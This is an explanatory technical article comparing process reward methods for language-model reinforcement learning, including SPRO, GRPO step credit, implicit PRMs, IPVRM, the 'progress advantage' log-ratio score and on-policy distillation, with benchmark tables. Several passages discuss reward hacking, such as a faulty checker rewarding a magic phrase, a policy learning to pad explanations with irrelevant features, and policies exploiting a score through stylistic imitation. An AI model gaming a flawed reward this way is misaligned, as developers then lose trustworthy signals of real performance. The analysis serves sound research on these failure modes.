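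SPRO takes a response's total at each token, subtracts the average total at that position across all responses long enough to reach it, and adds the difference to the GRPO advantage. Suppose three responses have totals of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at their fiftieth token. The average is 0.2, so those tokens get bonuses of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If only one response reaches the five-hundredth token, its bonus there is zero, so writing more text does not by itself earn a bonus.

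After 432 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 36.6 per cent with SPRO, 33.4 with PRIME and 32.3 with GRPO. SPRO's responses were also shorter. The method of comparison seems essential. With plain token scores and PRIME's grouping, accuracy fell from 35.6 to 11.4 per cent between steps 120 and 160. Running totals without the comparison by position delayed the collapse until about step 412, while the full method was still improving at step 596.

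SPRO's claimed time savings are less certain. Wu, Liang and colleagues report that SPRO needs 15 per cent of PRIME's computing time to reach the same accuracy. In their runs, a PRIME step took 3.9 times as long as a GRPO step. In PRIME's own experiments, a step took only 1.3 times as long as one with RLOO, which needs a similar amount of computation to GRPO. Part of the saving may therefore come from a slow implementation of PRIME.

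SPRO uses log-ratios as token rewards because every language model is the best policy for some reward function, but that function need not be the one the trainers want. A token gets a positive score simply because earlier updates made it more likely, so if those updates reinforced a bad behaviour, SPRO's bonus reinforces it again. The standard objective subtracts this same log-ratio as a KL penalty, whereas SPRO adds it. This rewards the policy for moving further in the direction it has already taken, with only the outcome reward as an outside correction.

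Wu, Liang and colleagues also argue that the policy should be a better reward model than a separate PRM, because training brings it close to the best policy. The earlier results give little support for this, since skill at solving problems and skill at scoring solutions evidently don't have to rise together. In the two most widely used versions of the implicit PRM, training on pairs cut the underlying model's accuracy on MATH from 45.2 to 25.8 per cent, and training on single labels cut it to 28.6. The KTO version solved slightly more problems than before training, but was the worst of the implicit PRMs at scoring.

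### The step credit already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that ordinary GRPO also assigns some credit to steps, because it combines the updates to any opening that several responses share. Suppose three of six responses share an opening, and one of those three is right, as are two of the other three. The group average is then 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong response has an advantage of −1.

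| Part of the right response | Responses that share it | Share of them that are right | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 3 | 1/3 | −0.33 |
| Next few tokens | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rest | 1 | 1 | +1 |

GRPO discourages this opening, even in the response that succeeded, because responses that begin with it fail more often than the group average. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all the group's tokens, as in common software.

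Sullivan and Koller see the negative update to a successful response's opening as a possible flaw, because it makes that response less likely in future. Their correction, λ-GRPO, adds a normalising factor for the shared openings. Training with it was about twice as fast.

Responses sampled in groups of 6 and 36 overlapped substantially during training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the credit stops where the responses diverge, and every later token in a response gets the same advantage. An error halfway through a long solution will usually be in text that no other response shares. The estimate is also very noisy when only two or three responses share an opening.

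### How free are the step scores?

The word "free" in the title of the 2024 paper refers to step labels. An implicit PRM still needs a judgement of every training response. These judgements are easy to get only where there is an answer key, a test suite or a large store of human preferences. For a legal memo or an experimental plan, someone would have to judge each response.

Errors in those judgements pass into the step scores. If the checker accepts an unsound solution, the implicit PRM learns to raise the probability of its unsound steps. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the checker accepts every response containing a certain phrase. The phrase raises the chance of acceptance from 0.25 to 1, so the best policy triples the phrase's probability, and the phrase scores +0.50. Everything after it scores zero. An outcome reward would give every token the same credit, but a well-trained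 implicit PRM would concentrate credit on the phrase, which could help the policy learn to use it sooner. Updating the PRM during training wouldn't fix this, because the new labels would come from the same faulty checker.

Even perfect outcome labels leave the credit for each step uncertain. The scores in the example were +0.32, −0.50 and +0.68, but +0.10, +0.20 and +0.20 have the same total and fit the label equally well. The proof by Yuan and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it ties each partial score to the learned rewards of every continuation the reference policy might write, and the training data include labels for only a few of those. The learned rewards for the rest depend on how the model generalises. Jia and colleagues showed that the value of single steps can be inferred from total scores when many labelled paths cross at the same points, but two long texts rarely share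 more than an opening.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested this on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, by comparing the implicit PRM with their own method, IPVRM. IPVRM also uses a log-ratio and outcome labels, but trains the score at every point in the response to predict the final outcome. A step's score is the change in this prediction across that step.

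| Base model | Best-of-N accuracy, implicit PRM | Best-of-N accuracy, IPVRM | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On three of the four base models, the two methods were almost equally good at choosing whole responses, but the implicit PRM was consistently worse at finding errors. This would be expected if its totals are roughly right but its credit for individual steps is not. The best implicit PRM scored 42.2, close to the 40.1 that the Qwen team got from Monte Carlo labels and well below the 56.5 from human labels, though the base models and training data differed.

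The test also used a format unfamiliar to the implicit PRM, which may explain some of its errors. The PRM's training solutions marked each step with an action such as "assess" or "verify", while those in ProcessBench did not. However, a PRM for reinforcement learning should cope with changes of format, since the policy may well produce them during training. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) likewise warns that implicit token rewards can fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

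IPVRM's remedy is close to the older method of training outcome reward models by copying the outcome label onto every token. Over many responses, the model can learn how often each kind of beginning leads to success. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also uses outcome labels, but trains a PRM to estimate whether a partial solution already contains an error. This estimate is closer to what ProcessBench measures than the chance of success.

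Gao, Chen and colleagues also trained policies with PRIME and SPRO. Their own full method uses IPVRM and updates likely tokens that the policy didn't choose. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | GRPO with answer check | PRIME | SPRO | Full method with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 37.7 |
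| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 10.3 |

PRIME's lead over the answer check shrank to less than a point on the Qwen models, and PRIME fell behind on both Llama models. SPRO did slightly better on three models and worse on the fourth. The results come from a team with a rival method, and the Llama models solved so few problems that small differences mean little. But the results suggest that the gains in the original papers depend on the starting model and the implementation.

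Better step scores seemed to help the policy. On the smallest Qwen model, adding the implicit PRM's scores to GRPO lowered average accuracy from 14.5 to 13.3 per cent, while adding IPVRM's scores in the same way raised it to 16.3 per cent. Both reward models learned from outcome labels alone, so the difference came from how they turned those labels into credit for each part of a response.

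## Process scores from a model that has already been trained: the progress advantage

An implicit process reward model (PRM) needs no step labels, but developers still have to collect outcome labels and train it. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues avoid both by using two models that already exist, one trained with reinforcement learning and an earlier version of the same model. They score each step by the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. They call this score the progress advantage and designed it for agents, whose steps are much more expensive to label than steps in mathematics.

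### Scores when replies are unpredictable

When a model writes a mathematics solution, the next state is always the text so far plus the token it just wrote. An agent also receives search results, error messages and replies from users, which it can't fully predict. Oh and colleagues show that the reward for one action is then

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

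where V*(s) is the value of state s, meaning the future reward that the best policy expects from there, minus its KL penalty. Without randomness, the expected next value is simply the next value, so the later values cancel when we add up the steps. The log-ratios then give the total reward apart from a constant, as in an implicit PRM. With randomness, the expected and actual values differ. The total reward then also depends on how lucky the replies were, and the two models' probabilities contain no information about that.

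Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room and can try one of two websites. Site A has a room half the time and site B never does. A booking earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy tries each site half the time. The table uses β = 0.455, as in the earlier example of log-ratio scores.

| Site | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the best policy | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
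| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.18 | 1 or 0, equally often |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0 |

Site A scores +0.18 whether or not it turns out to have a room. Adding the starting value of 0.32 gives 0.50, which is the average reward for trying site A, though the agent never gets exactly that reward. The log-ratio therefore measures how good the decision was, regardless of how it turned out.

Proposition 1 in the paper makes this exact. Let Q*(s, a) be the reward for an action plus the expected value of the next state. In each state, the best policy sets its probabilities to maximise the average of Q* − β log(π/π_ref). The solution is the earlier formula for the best policy, with Q* in place of the reward:

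$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Taking logarithms gives β log(π*/π_ref) = Q* − β log Z(s). Putting this back into the average shows that the value V* is β log Z(s), so

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=A^*(s,a)$$

This is the optimal advantage. Q* averages over the possible replies from a tool or user, so nobody has to model them. In the example, Q* is 0.5 for site A and 0 for site B, and V* is 0.32.

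Even when nothing is random, the log-ratio of a single token is an advantage. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) explains that it equals the token's reward plus the change in value. Unpredictable replies break only the link between the total score and the total reward.

Because the value includes the KL penalty, this advantage averages β times the KL divergence over the policy's own actions, or about 0.06 in the example. An ordinary advantage would average zero. The best policy's own text therefore scores above zero on average, and a long attempt tends to get a higher total than a short one even if the extra text achieves nothing.

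### From two models to one number

To use the method, a developer first picks the two models. Ideally, the reference is the exact model that reinforcement learning started from. That checkpoint was available for Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. For Gemma 4 and the Qwen models, the only earlier version available was the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For these models, the log-ratio therefore reflects everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation.

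Both models then process the finished attempt, and each assigns a probability to every token the agent wrote. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or +1.10. If the trained model instead gives it 0.05, the score is log 0.25, or −1.39. The team leaves out β, which multiplies every score equally and so can't change a ranking.

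Finally, the developer combines the token scores into step scores, and the step scores into one score for the attempt. Suppose a step consists of those two tokens. Its score is −0.29 if we add their scores, −0.14 if we average them, −1.39 if we take the lowest and +1.10 if we take the highest, so the sign depends on the rule. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of token and step rules. Their "lowest" rule takes the lowest log-probability under each model separately and then subtracts one from the other. These log-probabilities may belong to different tokens, in which case the difference isn't the advantage of either token.

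Scoring takes one pass of each model over the text, with no continuations to run. The main drawback is memory use, since two 9-billion-parameter models take up about 36 gigabytes.

### Choosing the best of eight attempts

The team had two agents attempt each task eight times and kept the attempt with the highest progress advantage. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Greedy decoding is a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

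| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B: random pick | Greedy | Progress advantage | Qwen3.5-9B: random pick | Greedy | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls) | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 41.6 | 32.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo (office tasks, banking, travel) | 38.8 | 48.5 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 34.5 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 |
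| Average | 33.1 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |

The progress advantage beat a random pick in all eight comparisons. On average it also beat every other selection method, the best of which averaged 33.6 per cent with Gemma and 55.8 per cent with Qwen. But greedy decoding, which makes one attempt instead of eight, did equally well on BFCL and better on AgentDojo. The gains over greedy decoding come entirely from WebShop and the airline tasks. There are only 50 airline tasks, so Gemma's 14-point gain there amounts to seven more tasks solved.

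In a separate WebShop test, the team compared the score with AgentPRM, a reward model trained on that benchmark. When they scored attempts from an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 33 of 100 tasks were solved with AgentPRM and 35 with the progress advantage. The team then trained the Qwen model on WebShop using GRPO with a KL penalty, and used the log-ratio between the trained model and the model before that training as the score. This solved 38 tasks. This version fits the theory best because it uses the correct reference model, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show that the reference caused the improvement.

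### Predicting success and finding the fatal step

An attempt's score can also help detect whether it has failed. The team measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. They compared the progress advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the same airline and retail customer service conversations.

| Agent | Airline: progress advantage | Airline: Claude judge | Retail: progress advantage | Retail: Claude judge |
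|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The progress advantage did better on three of the four airline comparisons, and the judge did much better on three of the four retail ones. Retail tasks often end with a single tool call, such as a refund, that determines the outcome and may be easy for a judge to check. The airline results are very uncertain. Qwen3-14B solved only 12 per cent of the 50 tasks, and the 95 per cent interval for its score runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement.

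One model pair can score another model's work. The Gemma pair predicted whether the two Qwen agents would succeed on airline tasks with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727, about as well as each agent's own pair did.

The third test was to find the step that ruined an attempt. Who&When is a collection of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, each with a label for the decisive mistake. The predicted mistake was the step with the lowest score. On one of the collection's two parts, this method did almost as well as AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 labelled failures. The task was hard for all methods, and a smoothed version of the score sometimes located the mistake better than the exact log-ratio. This is a little surprising if the exact log-ratio is the true advantage.

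### What a wrong reference costs

To find out how much the reference matters, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzle games, so they knew exactly which model training had started from. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes and every move has a predictable result, while in FrozenLake the player crosses ice and a move goes as intended only 80 per cent of the time. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and chose one by its average score.

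The method chose a successful attempt at every Sokoban puzzle when it used the true reference, but beat a random pick by only 4.1 percentage points when it used the base model as a stand-in. Averaging the parameters of the base and final models gave a better stand-in, which closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the base model and the true reference. Most of the main experiments used base models, so their results may understate how well the method works with the true reference.

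In FrozenLake, all three references gave similar gains over a random pick, and all fell far short of always finding a successful attempt. The theory predicts this, because some of the 128 attempts succeed through lucky slips on the ice, and a score for decisions can't identify them. The result isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who wants a finished piece of work should pick the lucky attempt, but a policy that learns from lucky attempts may learn to make bad decisions.

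There is still no reliable way to build a good stand-in. The team suggests that the reference should be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. Yet when they predicted success on airline tasks, simply averaging parameters mostly made the score worse, while a more elaborate way of merging the two models improved it.

### How much of the result is tuning?

The headline results use the best of the 25 combinations in each setting, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. If the combinations were independent and unrelated to quality, the best would still be expected to score about two standard errors above a random pick. For a random pick on the 50 airline tasks, one standard error is up to about five points, so chance could produce a gain of ten. The actual combinations overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but the measured gains over a random pick on these tasks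 were only 13.5 and 7.2 points.

The team also reports results with one fixed rule for each application. For choosing among attempts, the method's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, still the best of eight methods. For predicting success, it worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, which put it second, behind the Claude judge (2.00) and just ahead of a 14-billion-parameter PRM (4.12). These figures are more realistic, but the team picked the fixed rules for their performance on the same data. The paper is also inconsistent about the rule for choosing attempts. The text describes an average over tokens and a maximum over steps, while a table caption gives the last token and the last step.

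A fairer test chooses the best of the 25 rules in each of the eight success-prediction settings for plain log-probabilities as well as for the log-ratio. The log-ratio then had an average AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability alone and 0.695 for the reference model's. The reference model's log-probability therefore achieves about 84 per cent of the log-ratio's improvement over guessing. This can't be an effect of the later reinforcement learning, because the reference model predates it.

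One possible explanation is that success prediction compares attempts at different tasks, so a model could do well merely by assigning higher probability to conversations about easy requests. Choosing among eight attempts at the same task removes this advantage, but the paper doesn't report how plain log-probabilities with the same tuning perform on that test.

The log-ratio seems to correct one fault in using the trained model's log-probability as a score. In an airline conversation where the agent rightly refused to cancel a booking, that log-probability was low for correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The reference model gave them even lower probabilities, so their log-ratios were positive.

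### Is a released model the best policy?

Proposition 1 applies to the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, but a released model is whatever policy training had produced when the developers stopped. Oh and colleagues assume that this policy is close to the optimum, and admit that outsiders can hardly test this. The policies that Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained with PPO and GRPO ended well below the highest reward possible for their KL divergence, which casts some doubt on the assumption. The log-ratio is still an advantage but, as with SPRO, it may be for a different reward from the one the developers used.

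Many newer training methods, including DAPO, rely on clipping instead of a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The paper argues that models trained this way qualify too. Under its Proposition 2, if the ratio between the trained and reference probabilities always stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

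The mathematics is right, but training doesn't meet the condition. The formulas in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) show that GRPO clips the ratio between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the current batch, not the original reference. A token's probability can rise by 20 per cent in each batch, and six such rises take it from 0.2 to 0.6. If the condition held, no token could score more than log 1.2, or 0.18, so the score of +1.10 in the earlier example would be impossible. A policy can also stay near the reference without being optimal.

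Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide the most direct evidence on whether training makes good steps more likely. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO by sampling 16 actions from each version in the same situations. In FrozenLake, a program computed the exact value of every move. In a multi-round coding task, unit tests scored the code after each round.

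The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 per cent of coding situations. Its actions were slightly worse on average, although it completed more tasks. Training had mainly taught it to recover from errors. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the situation, it chose better actions 65.7 per cent of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3 per cent of the time in coding.

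This is a problem for the progress advantage because, wherever the trained model does worse on average than the reference model, actions with a higher probability ratio tend to be worse. This follows because the trained model's average action quality minus the reference model's equals the covariance between the ratio and quality, measured over the reference model's actions. The FrozenLake values assume perfect play afterwards, which may undervalue moves that suit an imperfect player. Even so, the log-ratio is probably most reliable just after a mistake and least reliable early in an attempt, where Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one.

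They also added up the log-ratios over complete attempts at command-line tasks. The total was about 228 for successful attempts by the trained model and about 26 for successful attempts by the untrained model. Since both groups had succeeded, the gap mostly reflects which model wrote the text. The total is therefore a poor way to compare attempts by different models, though it can still be useful for comparing attempts by the same model.

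### When the original reward was flawed

The log-ratio inherits any flaws in the reward, even if the model is trained perfectly. In the access-control experiment, training on the sufficiency score taught a policy to cite irrelevant features. The log-ratio of that policy to its starting version would score padded explanations highly, and a developer with only the two models might not know why.

The problem is worse when the same model writes and scores the attempts. Training has already multiplied the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Picking the attempts with the highest log-ratio favours the same responses again, much as a smaller KL coefficient would have done. This could help if training stopped before true reward peaked, but it would make over-optimisation worse if training had already passed the peak.

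The experiments can't show how serious this is, because the main ones only scored finished attempts, and Oh and colleagues didn't train a policy against the progress advantage. Picking the best of eight attempts is very light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.2. A policy in training could exploit the score much more, for instance by writing in the trained model's style, which evidently earns a high total whether or not it helps.

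### Reasoning models as judges of steps

A developer can also ask a model that has been through reinforcement learning to read a solution and find the first wrong step. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is PRM Necessary?* on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 83.7. The best PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3.

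Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on final answers develops a model's ability to judge reasoning steps. Their best evidence is a 7-billion-parameter base model that they trained only to get right answers. Its ProcessBench score rose together with its accuracy, and on easier problems the score rose first, mostly within 80 training steps. Some of that early rise may simply come from the model learning to follow the judging instructions.

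Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary. A 32-billion-parameter model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output scored 76.7, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 49.3. Much of the skill may therefore come from reasoning at length before giving a verdict, however the model learned to do so.

Skill at solving and skill at judging were correlated here, unlike in the implicit PRMs. QwQ-32B judged 83 per cent of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself, and 72 per cent when it couldn't. Solutions to harder problems are probably harder to judge too, so this doesn't prove that one skill causes the other.

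The gains were small when the two reasoning models picked the best of their own solutions. Given 32 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, QwQ-32B picked a correct one for 90 per cent of the problems and a majority vote did so for 86.7 per cent, a difference of one problem. The 72-billion-parameter PRM did no better than the majority vote.

A more serious weakness is that the models accepted many wrong solutions to hard problems. On one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its own 64 solutions, but only 2 of the 55 were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39, of which 10 were right. On several problems that QwQ-32B never solved, it accepted between 2 and 16 of its 64 solutions. If these verdicts were used as the reward, training would reinforce wrong solutions on the problems where an answer check gives no signal.

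### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation uses a trained model's probabilities to train another model. A student writes a response, a teacher assigns a probability to every token in it, and each token's advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is again +1.10. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the teacher to a chess coach who grades each of the player's own moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won.

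Large developers have adopted on-policy distillation much more readily than learned PRMs. Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports of its use, or the use of close variants, for Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Qwen team used it to reach a leading mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed.

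The method is closely related to the progress advantage. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows this by adding and subtracting the log-probability of any reference model in the distillation objective:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]$$

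Minimising the left side is the same as maximising a reward, the log-ratio of teacher to reference, minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1. If the reference is the model the teacher was trained from, this reward is the progress advantage.

With that coefficient, the student can't over-optimise the score. Its average score is minus its KL divergence from the teacher, so the maximum is zero, reached only when the two models agree. The student may copy the teacher's faults, but the objective doesn't reward exaggerating them.

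*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) removes this limit by multiplying the reward by a factor λ. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.6 under the teacher. The student's target probability for that token is 0.6 when λ is 1, 0.90 when λ is 2 and 0.98 when λ is 3. Raising λ above 1 helps if the teacher's training moved in a good direction and stopped too soon, but it also exaggerates any flaws the teacher acquired. *REOPD* (2026) warns that scaling all scores equally can amplify extreme ones, and that λ must be chosen again for each training setting.

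*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student on the log-ratio between a teacher and the teacher's starting version, a step that Oh and colleagues left out. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting version, so it learns the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher without having to copy the teacher. A small teacher can then help to train a larger student. But the student's target is no longer a model that anyone has tested, so protection against over-optimisation again depends on the size of the KL penalty.

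All these scores measure what the teacher prefers. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that standard distillation doesn't check whether the response succeeded, so a token in a failed solution gets a positive score whenever the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The teacher also has to judge text that it would not have written, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes how the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable further into a student's response. A fixed reward model has a similar problem when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

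A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a teacher's token scores will teach the student anything, either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training.
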